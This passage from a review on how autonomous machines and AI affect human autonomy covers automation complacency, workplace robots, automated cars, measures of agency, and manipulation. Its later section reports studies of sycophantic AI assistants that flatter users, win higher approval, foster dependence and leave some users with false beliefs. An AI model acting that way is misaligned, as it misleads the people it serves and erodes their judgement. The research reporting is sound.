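These are possibilities, and Formosa has little evidence on how often they occur. For example, he cites a review of robots for older adults that found few high-quality studies but some signs that robots reduce anxiety and loneliness. He suggests that these effects could raise self-esteem, which he counts among the attitudes that autonomy requires.

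Formosa and Prunkl disagree about whether people lose autonomy when they willingly delegate something important. Suppose a father lets software choose his daughter's school based on exam results and how she likes to learn. He understands how the software works, and nobody has pressured him. On Prunkl's account, he has not given up any autonomy. Formosa thinks he has, even if the software chooses well, because he has less control over an important part of his life.

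The father has lost no autonomy if autonomy is volition, since he endorses the arrangement. If autonomy is an effective capacity, whether he has lost any depends on whether he can reject the software's choice. Formosa's verdict requires the further assumption that autonomous people make their important decisions themselves. A patient who asks a surgeon she trusts to choose between two operations would then be less autonomous, which is hard to accept if she can change her mind at any time.

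Formosa is more persuasive about people who delegate often. Like the obedient wife who decides nothing for ten years, they may lose the ability to make their own decisions again. It also matters who decides which choices are important. Formosa says Sam's robot relieves him of choices he considers less valuable. The same robot would take a valued choice away from a man who enjoys choosing his clothes.

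### What reliable automation does to attention

The power to take a decision back is worth little to someone who isn't ready to use it. Mica Endsley, who studies how people work with automated systems, describes an *automation conundrum* in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). As engineers make a system more autonomous and more reliable, its operators have less *situation awareness*, which means knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next. They also become less likely to be able to take over when they need to. The conundrum can be set out in steps:

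1. The system handles more situations correctly, so its operator rarely has to act.
2. She pays less attention, because watching seldom makes a difference.
3. She loses track of what the system is doing and of the conditions around it.
4. When it fails, she has to work out what is happening before she can act, often with little time.

It is a conundrum because the usual way to fix a faulty machine is to make it more reliable, which makes this problem worse. A driver stays alert if her car drifts out of its lane every few minutes, but if it drifts only once a year, she may be looking at her phone when it does.

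It does not follow that more autonomous systems are more dangerous. The risk depends on two quantities:

crash rate = rate at which the automation fails × share of failures the driver does not correct

| Invented example | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Trips on which the automation fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failures the driver corrects | 90% | 50% |
| Trips that end in a crash | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

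The driver of Car B is much worse at taking over, but she crashes half as often. Even if she never corrected a failure, she would crash no more often than the driver of Car A. To test the conundrum, researchers therefore have to measure what people notice and how they perform after a failure separately from how well the person and machine perform together on ordinary days. The overall result alone can hide a loss of readiness to take over.

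The results may also depend on who takes part. Volunteers who have used a system for only an hour have no settled habits of checking it. A control room crew may have rehearsed failures for years, and their other duties may keep them informed about the plant. Findings about one group may therefore not hold for the other. Endsley, in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, also says that maintaining awareness requires careful design of the interface and the way people and automation share the work. The conundrum is therefore a tendency that designers can counteract.

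The conundrum is about control, which people can lose without losing autonomy. A train passenger, for example, cannot take over from the driver and never needed to. But a partly automated car depends on its owner to step in. She may also have handed over the driving only because she believed she could take it back at any moment. If she was wrong, her consent was not properly informed, and the delegation does not meet Prunkl's own condition.

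This is a difficult case for Prunkl's claim that a machine's own autonomy never reduces human autonomy. The driver loses her readiness because the car drives well without her. If she had to approve every manoeuvre, she would have a reason to watch the road, although Formosa notes that people tend to follow a machine's advice uncritically even when the decision is formally theirs. Prunkl is still right to deny an *inherent* trade-off, as the example of the train passenger shows. But Prunkl attributes the risks mainly to how and where people use autonomous systems and to how unpredictable some systems are, and the driver can lose her readiness even when the car is predictable and she uses it as most people would.

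### Robots at work

Factories have used robots long enough for researchers to look for effects on whole industries. In *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (2023; published in *Research Policy* in 2024), Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev combined surveys of workers in 20 European countries from 2010, 2015 and 2021 with data on industrial robots in 14 industries. The study draws on self-determination theory, but it measures autonomy by whether workers can choose or change the order of their tasks, their methods and their speed, which is discretion rather than volition in this report's terms.

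A simple comparison between industries could mislead, because employers might buy robots mainly for jobs in which workers already had little say. Nikolova and colleagues therefore predicted how quickly each industry would adopt robots from how quickly the same industry adopted them in the other countries, and used only the predicted part of adoption. They reasoned that conditions in one country's car plants do not make carmakers elsewhere buy robots. The method cannot correct for workers who choose an industry because of how much freedom it offers.

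They found that doubling robotisation, defined as the growth in robots per worker over four years, lowered autonomy by about 1 per cent. The autonomy index has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so 1 per cent is half a point, or a twentieth of a standard deviation. Work also became 0.9 per cent less meaningful. The effects on competence and relatedness were also negative, but less robust.

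To show that such effects add up, Nikolova and colleagues estimate that autonomy would fall by 7.5 per cent if the food and drink industry, with 74 robots per 10,000 workers, caught up with the car industry, with 629. They get this figure by multiplying the effect of one doubling of robotisation by 7.5, which probably makes it too high. Their measure of robotisation behaves like a logarithm for large numbers, so each doubling lowers autonomy by about the same amount. Going from 74 robots to 629 takes just over three doublings, which suggests a fall of around 3 per cent.

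The loss of autonomy also varied widely between jobs. It was concentrated among workers with repetitive tasks and disappeared among people who worked with computers. Dealing with clients may have offset some of the loss, though the evidence for this is weaker. Higher education reduced the effect, while age and gender made no clear difference. Glawe and colleagues summarise these findings by saying that robotisation had positive effects when combined with computer work or social tasks, but Nikolova and colleagues mainly report that such work cancels or reduces a harm.

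Nikolova and colleagues explain such differences using a study of a hospital pharmacy by Barrett and colleagues (2012), in which a robot that stored and dispensed drugs affected people in opposite ways. Pharmacists got medicines faster and had more time to advise patients. Their assistants, who used to know where everything went, now loaded the robot and put each item where it directed. Technicians gained status because the robot often got stuck and only they were allowed to fix it, even though some assistants knew how. The assistants therefore lost out partly because of the robot and partly because of the rule about who could fix it.

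In 2021, however, robotisation was associated with more autonomy. Workers may have adapted and learned to benefit from the robots. But the sample had also changed. Interviewers worked by telephone during the pandemic and reached more graduates, who made up 54 per cent of the sample, compared with roughly 30 per cent in the earlier years. Graduates may also have had unusual freedom in that period.

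Even the earlier results are indirect evidence about machine autonomy. Nikolova and colleagues knew how many robots each industry had, but not how autonomous the robots were or whether a given respondent worked near one. Their sample also leaves out anyone who had lost a job to a robot and not found another. A study of six European countries, cited in Brookings' *Robots make your work less meaningful*, found that one robot could displace 3.4 workers. Displaced workers may have lost much more autonomy than people who kept their jobs but now have less say over the pace of their work.

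Two other surveys that Glawe and colleagues cite seem to contradict each other. In Finland, Turja and colleagues found that workplaces without robots more often met people's psychological needs, including the need for autonomy. In China, hospitality and tourism employees whose jobs involved service robots reported more autonomy. Both surveys concerned autonomy as a psychological need, so the difference between discretion and volition does not by itself explain the conflict.

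The type of robot may explain some of the difference between the Finnish and Chinese results. A factory robot can set the pace for the people beside it, while a hotel robot that carries towels upstairs may leave a receptionist free to decide how to help a guest. Workers with robots may also have differed from those without them from the start. Finnish workplaces without robots could include more professional jobs with a lot of freedom, and Chinese hotels could have introduced robots first among staff who already had more say in their work. Neither comparison can show what would happen if the same people began working with a robot.

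Glawe and colleagues also describe a survey by Kaur and colleagues of people who had experience with collaborative robots. Respondents associated help given when they needed it with more autonomy than either constant help or no help, although younger respondents preferred no help. If this pattern holds, increasing a machine's assistance does not steadily increase or decrease autonomy, and the best amount differs from person to person.

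### One car and two people

An automated car can help a disabled person travel more, make a driver less ready to take over, and leave both unaware of how it chose the route. In *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) start from the principle, set out in a 2020 European report on the ethics of automated vehicles, that these vehicles should protect people's capacity to decide about their movements and to pursue their own idea of a good life. Santoni de Sio and Fossa show that these two aims require different car designs.

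Drivers decide how fast to go, when to overtake and how much room to leave a cyclist, and some of these are moral decisions. A car that preserves the driver's ability to make these decisions has to share control. But a blind woman needs a car that never hands the driving back to her. She would gain much more than free time from it, because it could help her get to work, medical appointments and friends' homes.

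| | Blind passenger | Experienced driver |
|---|---|---|
| **Manual car** | Cannot travel alone | Makes every driving decision |
| **Partly automated car** | Still cannot travel alone | Keeps the power to decide, but may not be ready to use it |
| **Fully automated car** | Can travel alone | Gains free time, but gives up the driving decisions |

More machine autonomy never reduces the passenger's autonomy, because she had no driving decisions to lose, but only full automation helps her. For the driver, shared control can be the worst arrangement. Santoni de Sio and Fossa point to accidents involving automated Tesla and Uber vehicles as evidence that shared control does not yet allow for distraction, even when the car prompts its user to pay attention. The driver therefore has to supervise a car that gives her little reason to watch, and she cannot safely spend the time on anything else. Full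 automation removes this problem because nobody has to be ready to take over.

*Artificial intelligence and human autonomy* (Fossa, 2024) compares automated cars with ordinary navigation systems. A navigation system recommends a route using criteria its makers chose, which may not match what the driver cares about that day. She may not notice the mismatch, but she is steering and can take a different route. An automated car both chooses the route and drives it, so its passenger can't change course just by steering.

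This often serves her well, because the car has information about traffic jams and closed roads that she lacks. But she may have reasons that the car's makers never considered, such as avoiding a neighbourhood where she feels unsafe or a street where cameras collect data about passing cars. The makers may also have undisclosed reasons for choosing a route. Fossa raises the possibility of routes that take potential customers past particular shops and restaurants. A passenger who arrived on time might never learn that an advertiser had paid for the detour.

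The blind passenger is the most exposed to this. She has gained more from the car than anyone, but she cannot see where it is going or take over the driving, so the car can greatly increase her agency and also make her easier to exploit.

Fossa considers letting users set their own criteria, but he doubts that settings can capture what people want. Someone might want to avoid a certain neighbourhood on most days but not on the way to hospital, or accept a route past the shops except when she is late for work. He concludes that some trade-off will probably remain with these vehicles. His examples count mainly against settings that users fix in advance. A passenger who can ask the car why it is turning left, and tell it not to, does not have to foresee every reason she might have to object.

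Other people also have a stake in the route. A city that could direct all its automated cars might reduce congestion and energy use, but less effectively if every passenger insisted on her own preferences. Sending a passenger the long way round to relieve a crowded bridge restricts her discretion as much as a detour past a restaurant does. But she can have a say in the city's policy, and Santoni de Sio and Fossa count the chance to influence transport policy as a form of autonomy in its own right. They recall a road-building scheme in which planners asked citizens which route a new road should take, but not whether they needed the road.

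### When a trade-off arises

Sally and the blind passenger are enough to refute the idea of a fixed total, because each gains autonomy when a machine acts without her. In the other cases, a more autonomous machine reduces someone's autonomy under at least one of four conditions:

- It takes over decisions that she values, or leaves her mainly with tasks that involve no decisions.
- She still has to take over when it fails, but has too little to do to stay ready.
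- It acts on priorities that are not hers, and she cannot discover or change them.
- She cannot refuse to use it, or stop using it, without losing something important.

These conditions depend on the machine's autonomy to different degrees. A company can hide an advertiser's interest in a printed map or reveal it in a fully automated car, so hidden priorities are a separate problem, though machine autonomy makes them harder to notice and escape. Loss of readiness depends on machine autonomy much more directly, but only while the system still needs a person to step in when it fails. Management was partly responsible for the pharmacy assistants' loss, since the hospital could have let them repair the robot they loaded.

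The last condition can begin to apply after the design is finished. Suppose a woman buys an automated car and uses it willingly, though she could just as easily take the bus. Her neighbours buy the same car, the bus company loses its passengers, and the route closes. Her car is the same and she may like it as much as before, but if its maker changes the terms, she can no longer refuse them and still get to work.

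## Whether feeling self-directed is enough

The woman whose bus route closed may use her automated car as willingly as before, although she can no longer do without it. She might answer a questionnaire about autonomy the same way before and after the closure. Cases like hers support an objection to designing for volition. Self-determination theory defines autonomy as an experience, and experiences can be mistaken, so designers who aim only at the experience may make people feel self-directed when they are not.

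A feeling of control can also be easier to provide than control itself. Suppose a feeding robot has a slider for the speed of the fork, but its makers never connected it to the motor. A user who moves the slider and finds the next bite comfortable may feel more in charge than someone whose robot has no slider, yet she has no more control. Researchers produced a similar gap between felt and actual control when they moved people's muscles with electrical pulses.

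In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) distinguish autonomy from the sense of autonomy, which they say can be mistaken. They still think the sense matters because, on their account, full autonomy includes self-respect, and self-respect includes seeing oneself as able to run one's own life. A person who has plenty of options but feels unfit to choose among them therefore lacks full autonomy. Designers have reason to protect the sense of autonomy, but they cannot treat it as proof that a person is autonomous.

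### Endorsement that survives the facts

Defenders of self-determination theory can reply that it never equated autonomy with a pleasant sense of being in charge. Bennett and Mekler (2024) point out in *Beyond Intrinsic Motivation* that the theory counts integrated motivation, in which people value an activity on reflection, as no less autonomous than intrinsic motivation, in which they enjoy the activity itself. A man who finds his physiotherapy dull can do it with full volition because he wants to walk again.

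This is a good answer to the worry about momentary pleasure. It does less for the owner of the robot with the dead slider, who could reflect for a week and go on endorsing it, because her reflection starts from the belief that the slider works. She needs a fact, and more reflection will not supply it. One remedy is to ask for more than the theory's questionnaires do:

1. She feels willing while she uses the machine.
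2. She endorses using it when she thinks it over.
3. She would still endorse using it if she knew how it worked and what it was doing to her.

The slider's owner fails the third test. That test concerns what she would think in other circumstances, so nobody can tell whether she passes by asking how she feels now.

The car owner passes all three tests. She knows that the bus no longer runs, and she still likes her car. But she has lost part of her effective capacity to choose, which Prunkl's definition of autonomy includes. So well-informed people can endorse their situation and still lack the power to refuse, like the contented staff whose employer could dismiss them without appeal.

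### Questionnaires and clock hands

Researchers mostly study people's experience with robots by asking them about it. Questionnaires on autonomy include statements about choice, control, being oneself and acting in line with one's true self. Questionnaires on the sense of agency also cover control and free will, but not being oneself.

The main alternative is the timing test for *intentional binding*, the perceived shortening of the delay between an action and its effect. A typical experiment runs like this:

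1. A participant presses a key, and a tone follows after a short delay.
2. She estimates the delay, or reports where a clock hand stood, from which the researchers work out how long it seemed.
3. The researchers repeat the procedure with a simulated key press, so that she hears the tone without having acted.
4. They compare the two results.

binding = perceived delay without her action − perceived delay with her action

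Suppose the real delay is 400 milliseconds. If a participant judges it to be 390 when she does nothing and 310 when she presses the key, the binding is 80 milliseconds. If the binding drops to 40 when a robot shares the task, the researchers infer that her sense of agency is weaker.

This method is useful because participants don't have to describe a feeling they may never have put into words, and they have little reason to give a flattering answer. But it captures only the immediate link between an act and its effect, before any reflection. A gambler pressing the button on a slot machine might show strong binding while wishing he were at home.

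Glawe and colleagues limited their review to robots that can run without a human operator. They searched five databases and found 728 records, or 530 after removing duplicates within each search round. The first author screened titles and abstracts and kept 201. Two of the researchers then read the full texts independently and agreed on 22 studies, published between 2011 and early 2024. Fifteen were about autonomy and seven were about the sense of agency. Five of those seven used intentional binding.

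Glawe and colleagues sorted the factors that might matter into five groups. None showed a clear direction:

| Group | A finding of more autonomy or agency | A finding of less, or of no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to robots | People felt more agency after watching a robotic hand make a movement like their own | In two experiments, people felt less agency doing a task with a robot than alone |
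| Robot's communication | Eye contact went with more agency than an averted gaze | The robot's facial expression made no difference |
| Robot's adaptiveness | Children playing a diabetes game felt more autonomy when the robot offered choices and acknowledged their mood | Letting adult learners skip questions and ask their own did not raise autonomy |
| Human-like appearance | People felt more agency with a human-like robot than with a bare motor | Instructions from a robot and from a person had the same effect on agency |
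| Individual differences | Men who saw a care robot as masculine reported more autonomy | Men more prone to stereotyping reported less |

The evidence in any single cell is limited. The robot in the diabetes game also supported the children's competence and relatedness, so the choices it offered may not explain the result. Four of the 22 studies measured the experience with a single question, and Glawe and colleagues did not formally grade the studies' quality.

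For designers, the most important gap is still the lack of evidence linking the two kinds of measure. One experiment combined intentional binding with a question, but the question was about control, not volition. A robot might therefore strengthen binding without increasing volition.

One experiment in the review, by Yu and colleagues (2023), shows how easily a machine can change how self-directed people feel. People met a delivery robot in an urban space. On a questionnaire, they reported a greater sense of agency when the robot displayed the path it was about to take, and a weaker one when it displayed the path it predicted they would take. They felt pressure to follow the predicted path, although nobody had told them to.

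The first display gave people information they could use, so the feeling probably reflected a real gain. The second is harder to interpret. The pedestrian could still walk anywhere she could before, but the display resembles Velleman's dinner invitation because she could no longer take another route without departing from a forecast. If she kept to the predicted path to avoid an awkward moment, the robot did influence her.

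Designers could remove the discomfort by hiding the prediction, which would solve the problem if only the display influenced her. But if the robot also used its prediction to edge her towards one side of the pavement, hiding it would restore her feeling of agency without removing that influence.

### The six spheres

People can also feel autonomous in one part of their dealings with a machine and not in another. Peters and colleagues distinguish six *spheres of experience* in which technology can satisfy or frustrate psychological needs, and they suggest ways to measure each. The table applies the spheres to a man who plays a puzzle game on his phone, an expanded version of an example of theirs:

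| Sphere | What it covers | The puzzle game |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Deciding to get the technology | He installs it because he wants to |
| Interface | Using the controls and screens | An update lets him pick any puzzle and start it with one tap |
| Task | Doing the particular things it offers | He solves each puzzle willingly |
| Behaviour | The wider activity it supports | For a game, this is hardly separate from the task |
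| Life | How his life goes as a whole | He plays past midnight and drops things he cares about more |
| Society | Effects on everyone, including non-users | His family, who have never opened the game, eat without him |

Suppose he rates his autonomy from 1 to 5 before and after the update. His rating rises from 3 to 5 for the interface and from 3 to 4 for the task, but falls from 4 to 2 for his life. The one-tap start accounts for both the rise for the interface and the fall for his life. A team that asked only about the interface would report a success. A team that averaged the three ratings would also report progress, since the average rises from 3.3 to 3.7. Only the rating for his life shows that the update did harm.

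The questionnaire Peters and colleagues offer for the life sphere includes the statement "I spend more time on the technology than I feel I should", which lets people compare their use of a product with their own standards. The spheres can also diverge in the other direction. Jonathan Ko found it tiring to steer a fork with a mouth joystick, but it still helped him eat as he wished.

Research on robots has hardly begun to study the wider spheres. None of the 22 studies that Glawe and colleagues reviewed used this framework, and most of their measures concerned the interface or the task. Many of the statements did not distinguish the two. Someone who agrees that a service robot gives her "various options and choices" could mean the buttons on its screen or the jobs it can do. Only two interview studies covered behaviour or life in any depth. They raised the possibility that people would become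 too attached to a robot, or would decline because it did too much for them.

### Enjoying what one would rather not do

Bennett and Mekler provide evidence that people experience something like the puzzle player's predicament. They asked 497 people to describe a technology they used often and to answer questions about why they used it. About half had to pick a technology they felt good about, and the rest one they did not. Bennett and Mekler then used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers, and found five motivational profiles.

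People in one profile found the technology interesting and fun, scoring about 5 out of 7 on intrinsic motivation. But they also scored very high on *amotivation*, which means acting without really intending to or seeing the value of it. In this group, 73 per cent had written about social media, and 63 per cent described compulsion or empty habits, compared with 20 per cent or fewer in every other profile. One wrote that Instagram could be inspiring but would "hold me back from achieving my dreams". Bennett and Mekler call this state *hedonic amotivation*.

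Several familiar measures would not have revealed the problem. These users rated their technology as easy to use, scoring it only slightly lower than people with the most autonomous motivation did, and they felt about as responsible for the results of using it. But their satisfaction of the need for autonomy was well below average. This supports the reply on behalf of self-determination theory, because the autonomy questionnaire distinguished their enjoyment from volition.

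The result poses another problem for self-determination theory, which treats intrinsic motivation as autonomous by definition and traces it to the satisfaction of the three needs. These people had plenty of intrinsic motivation but little need satisfaction. Bennett and Mekler suggest two explanations. One is a "bubble" in which an app satisfies people's needs from moment to moment, through choices and contacts that play no part in the rest of their lives. The other is that novelty and stimulation can make an activity enjoyable without satisfying any of the three needs. Researchers could test these explanations with the questionnaires for different spheres. People in a bubble would report high need satisfaction while using the app and low satisfaction in life. If the enjoyment came from novelty and stimulation instead, they would report low satisfaction in both.

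The percentages don't measure how common compulsive use is, because Bennett and Mekler asked half the participants for a technology they did not feel good about. The study also leaves out users who have not noticed that anything is wrong, since participants could only report problems they had noticed. Those users are the most difficult cases for a theory based on experience.

### Losing skill and values without noticing

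People who take advice from an AI system may not notice its effect on their autonomy. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) discuss how such advice affects *domain-specific autonomy*, the capacity to govern oneself within one area of skill, such as diagnosing patients. A doctor can lose some autonomy at work without losing any at home. Domain-specific autonomy consists of *skilled competence*, the ability to make informed judgements in the area, and *authentic value formation*, the capacity to develop values and preferences there that are genuinely one's own.

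Decision support can weaken people's competence while they are using it, because it usually fails without warning. A radiologist who sees that a patient has not held his breath during a scan knows the image will be poor, but an AI system that misreads an unusual case may give no sign of trouble and may even report high confidence. People rely on feelings of doubt or ease to decide when to slow down and check. If the work feels equally smooth whether the system is right or wrong, the doctor can no longer rely on those feelings, and she cannot tell when her decisions serve her patients.

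Competence can also fade. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which auditors who had mostly worked with support systems were worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience, and doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses. In another study, students gave each other better feedback with an AI tool than they did after it was taken away, but this may show only that they had never learned to do it alone. The studies suggest that people can feel more or less competent than they are. They may trust a faulty system because everything seems to be going well, and later distrust their own sound judgement because they have grown used to having help.

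Not every such loss matters. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer who can no longer write code unaided may be better off if she achieves more with an assistant. They worry more about people losing the ability to make decisions and keep their own values.

On their account, a change in someone's values is authentic only if she could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits who she is. They argue that decision support can change people's values without those people noticing. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had people write about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that the researchers had biased towards one side. Participants tended to write posts that matched the bias and to express similar opinions afterwards. Only 10 per cent detected the bias when it agreed with their existing view, and only 30 per cent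 when it did not.

Vicente and Matute (2023) found that people who had classified medical images with a biased system continued to make more errors after the researchers removed it. The study covered only mistakes about images in one further task, so it is weak evidence that values drift over years, which Buijsman and colleagues present as a hypothesis.

Their condition also needs to be applied carefully, because people absorb many values from parents and friends without noticing at the time, and most of those values are not alien to them. Whether a value is alien to someone depends on how she responds when she learns where it came from. Researchers could show the participants in such an experiment how the assistant was biased and ask for their opinions again. Someone who kept her new view after considering its source would have a much better claim to it than someone who dropped it in annoyance.

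### Hidden influence

The biased writing assistant raises the question of manipulation. Laitinen and Sahlgren use a definition by Susser and colleagues, on which manipulative technology imposes hidden influences on people by exploiting weaknesses in how they make decisions. This separates manipulation from coercion, which changes a person's options, and from persuasion, which openly offers reasons or incentives. Suppose the maker of an automated car earns money when passengers stop at a certain restaurant:

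| Influence | What the car does | What the passenger is likely to feel |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | It offers a discount and mentions that the restaurant pays for the suggestion | Free to decline |
| Coercion | It refuses to drive on until she has ordered | Forced |
| Deception | It tells her falsely that everywhere else has closed | Free, but short of options |
| Manipulation | It detects that she is tired and lonely, and times its suggestion accordingly without telling her | That stopping was her own idea |

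Coercion is the easiest of these to detect with a questionnaire, because the passenger knows about it and resents it. Manipulation works best when she feels nothing unusual. A company that tested all four versions and kept the one passengers rated highest for autonomy could therefore end up with the manipulative one.

Laitinen and Sahlgren do not think recommendations are manipulative in themselves. A music service that suggests a song adds an option and leaves the listener to decide. Recommendations become manipulative through features such as secrecy. They hold that designers should use only deliberate prompting that they could openly declare and the user could accept. The tired passenger's car fails this test for much the same reason that the robot with the dead slider failed the test of informed endorsement.

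Buijsman and colleagues think that manipulation of values is especially hard to undo. Removing a machine may be enough if it has only interfered with someone's competence, but if it has changed her values, she will assess the change partly by the values it gave her. Christman's test, in which she reflects on how she acquired her values, offers some protection, though a sufficiently thorough manipulator might also have taught her not to mind how she acquired them.

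Machines can also fail to respect people in less dramatic ways. A recommendation system that learns from clicks responds to what people want at the moment, and may miss what they want to want. Laitinen and Sahlgren give the example of a gaming addict who is trying to stop but keeps receiving suggestions for new games. Each click is voluntary, yet the system works against a goal he set for himself.

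Laitinen and Sahlgren say that a machine is subject to norms about what it *ought to be* like, but has no duties because it is not a moral agent. A clock ought to show the right time, but only the clockmaker has a duty to make it do so. Similarly, a recommendation system ought not to manipulate people, and those who design, sell and run it have a duty to ensure that it doesn't.

They also list *cognitive heteronomy*, in which a person willingly defers to someone else instead of forming her own judgement. They want AI systems to discourage this, but they accept that people can autonomously delegate tasks. The two positions are compatible if the person can still judge whether the delegation serves her. A patient who lets her doctor choose a drug can still judge this if she notices when the drug isn't working and is ready to say so.

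### Assistants that people approve of

Researchers can use AI assistants to test whether people approve of exchanges that may weaken their judgement. The largest study so far is *Who's in Charge?* (2026) by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. They used AI models to look for the *potential* for each of these in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

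Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. But in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 per cent had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment. Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a partner and apparently sent its replies word for word.

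Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher approval rate than average. Approval was also above average where users had visibly adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users had acted against their own values, partly because the researchers treated regret as one sign of this. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude, for example, later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

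The pattern is consistent with the idea that people withdraw approval only once they notice a problem, but it does not prove it. Users chose whether to give ratings, and each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked the useful parts of an exchange that also misled her. The data also do not show how she would have rated a different answer.

Experiments can make that comparison. Several have tested *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI models to agree with and flatter users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one of them, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives. Participants rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

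Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed people for longer. Their five studies had 3,075 participants in total, and one lasted three weeks. By the end of that study, users of a sycophantic assistant were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When people could choose between response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. As with the puzzle game, satisfaction with the product accompanied a loss elsewhere in life, though here the loss concerned relatedness more directly than autonomy.

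A preference for agreeable assistants doesn't always come with measurable harm. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same model different instructions and assigned each participant one version. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers, the version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9 per cent on a test of truthfulness, compared with 59.6 per cent for the model without special instructions and 8.7 per cent for the most sycophantic version. Yet participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

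In one of the two studies, 200 people discussed policy questions such as the four-day working week. In the other, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. The version of the model they used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions or to the quality of the finished emails. Participants rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary model.

These results are a reason not to assume that every agreeable assistant damages its users' judgement. But the conversations were short, and the policy questions had no agreed answers to check people's reasoning against. People who talked to the accurate version were more likely than users of the ordinary model to become less confident in their opinions. Someone who becomes less sure about the four-day week after hearing a good objection may be judging better, even if she likes the assistant less for raising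 it.

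## How designers can divide control between person and machine

How much people like an assistant is a poor guide to how much it should do for them, so designers need other ways to divide the work. In *blended control*, a machine mixes its own commands with the user's from moment to moment. In *ask-or-act control*, it calculates before each action whether to go ahead or check with her. In *configurable delegation*, the user decides in advance what the machine carries out, what needs her approval, and who makes the final decision. A feeding robot could use all three methods by steadying the fork as its user steers, asking before bringing the fork near her face, and following her standing instructions about everything else.

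### Mixing two commands

The robot arm that Collier and colleagues tested used blended control, giving the machine's command a weight of α and the person's a weight of 1 − α. Suppose α is 0.4. The person moves the joystick to send the arm left at 10 centimetres per second, and the software tries to send it right at 5. Counting left as positive, the arm moves at:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 centimetres per second

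The arm moves in the direction she wanted, but at less than half the speed. To reach 10 centimetres per second she would have to command 20, which may be more than the joystick allows. When α is two-thirds, her command and the software's cancel and the arm stays still, and when α is higher, the arm moves right.

She sees only that the arm is moving slowly, and can't tell whether the software is opposing her input, has predicted the wrong piece of food, or is slowing down for safety. This makes it hard to judge how blended control affects volition. She may fully endorse having a steadier hand but be unable to say which parts of a particular movement she endorses. Showing her the software's predicted target would help, as would giving her a simple way to lower α.

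The software helps only if it has predicted the user's goal correctly, so some systems wait to assist until the prediction is fairly certain. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) compares a blending method of this kind with one that assists throughout the movement. Helping early can make sense even when the goal is uncertain. If a strawberry and a piece of melon lie side by side, a robot can lower the fork towards both, because that movement is the same for either, and let the user choose between them by controlling the sideways movement.

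The same paper predicted that people would prefer the methods that gave them more help, citing earlier work in which users wanted more assistance with difficult tasks even though they had less control. Studies with disabled users do not show a general preference for more help, even though picking up food with a robot arm is difficult.

### How much help people want

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' first ten participants showed no clear preference for a more automated feeding robot. The researchers then repeated the comparison online with eight more people, who watched videos of an actor. Their answers were weak evidence that people may want the least automation, despite the extra effort, if they expect the robot to make certain mistakes often. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with eight people only a very large difference would have been.

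The effort of staying in control also depends on the setting. In a related study by the same team, participants preferred to give the robot spoken commands when they ate alone, but preferred a web app when they ate with someone else. A command such as "Alexa, ask the robot to feed me an apple" is easy to give when alone, but interrupts the conversation at a shared table.

Kim and colleagues (2012) had people with spinal cord injuries use an assistive arm for pushing and reaching, in modes ranging from fully manual to fully automatic. *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) describes research of this kind in which users preferred manual control although it took more effort. Their satisfaction hardly depended on how well the task went when they steered the robot themselves, but the robot's errors made them much less satisfied when it worked automatically.

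*Cyber Human Interaction* suggests that manual control lets people regain some of the autonomy and competence they have lost to a disability. People may also prefer it because they forgive their own mistakes more readily than a machine's. Researchers could separate the two explanations by making the automatic mode flawless. If users still chose to steer, fear of errors would not be the reason. *Cyber Human Interaction* acknowledges that the samples in this research are small. Someone who enjoys steering an arm for an afternoon in a laboratory may also feel differently about doing it at every meal.

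Designers who want to preserve the sense of agency also need to know how it declines as help increases. It might fall a little with each extra bit of help, in which case every gain in speed reduces it. Alternatively, there might be a tipping point, an idea associated with work by Coyle and colleagues (2012). A designer could then add help with little loss of agency until she gets close to that point, after which the feeling would fade quickly.

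An average could hide the differences in when users lose their sense of agency. Suppose half of a robot's users lose it once α passes 0.2, and the other half only once α passes 0.8. A designer who set α at 0.5 for everyone would take that sense away from the first half and deny the second half help they would have accepted. Designers would do better to let people adjust α, or to start with a low α and offer to raise it.

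People do seem to differ in this way. The survey by Kaur and colleagues linked help when needed with more autonomy than constant help or none. According to Glawe and colleagues, women and older respondents in particular reported this benefit. Because this was a survey, it cannot show that the timing of the help caused the difference. "When needed" also does not specify who decides that a worker needs help. A worker who would be glad of help she had asked for could be annoyed by a robot that gave the same help whenever she slowed down.

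In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) varied how much help people got from a decision-support system. They had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten 40-second videos. Each video ended with the drone in trouble, for example because of strong wind or a low battery, and the participant had to choose one of six actions to save it. For some participants, the system greyed out all but four, two or one of the actions, always leaving the correct one available.

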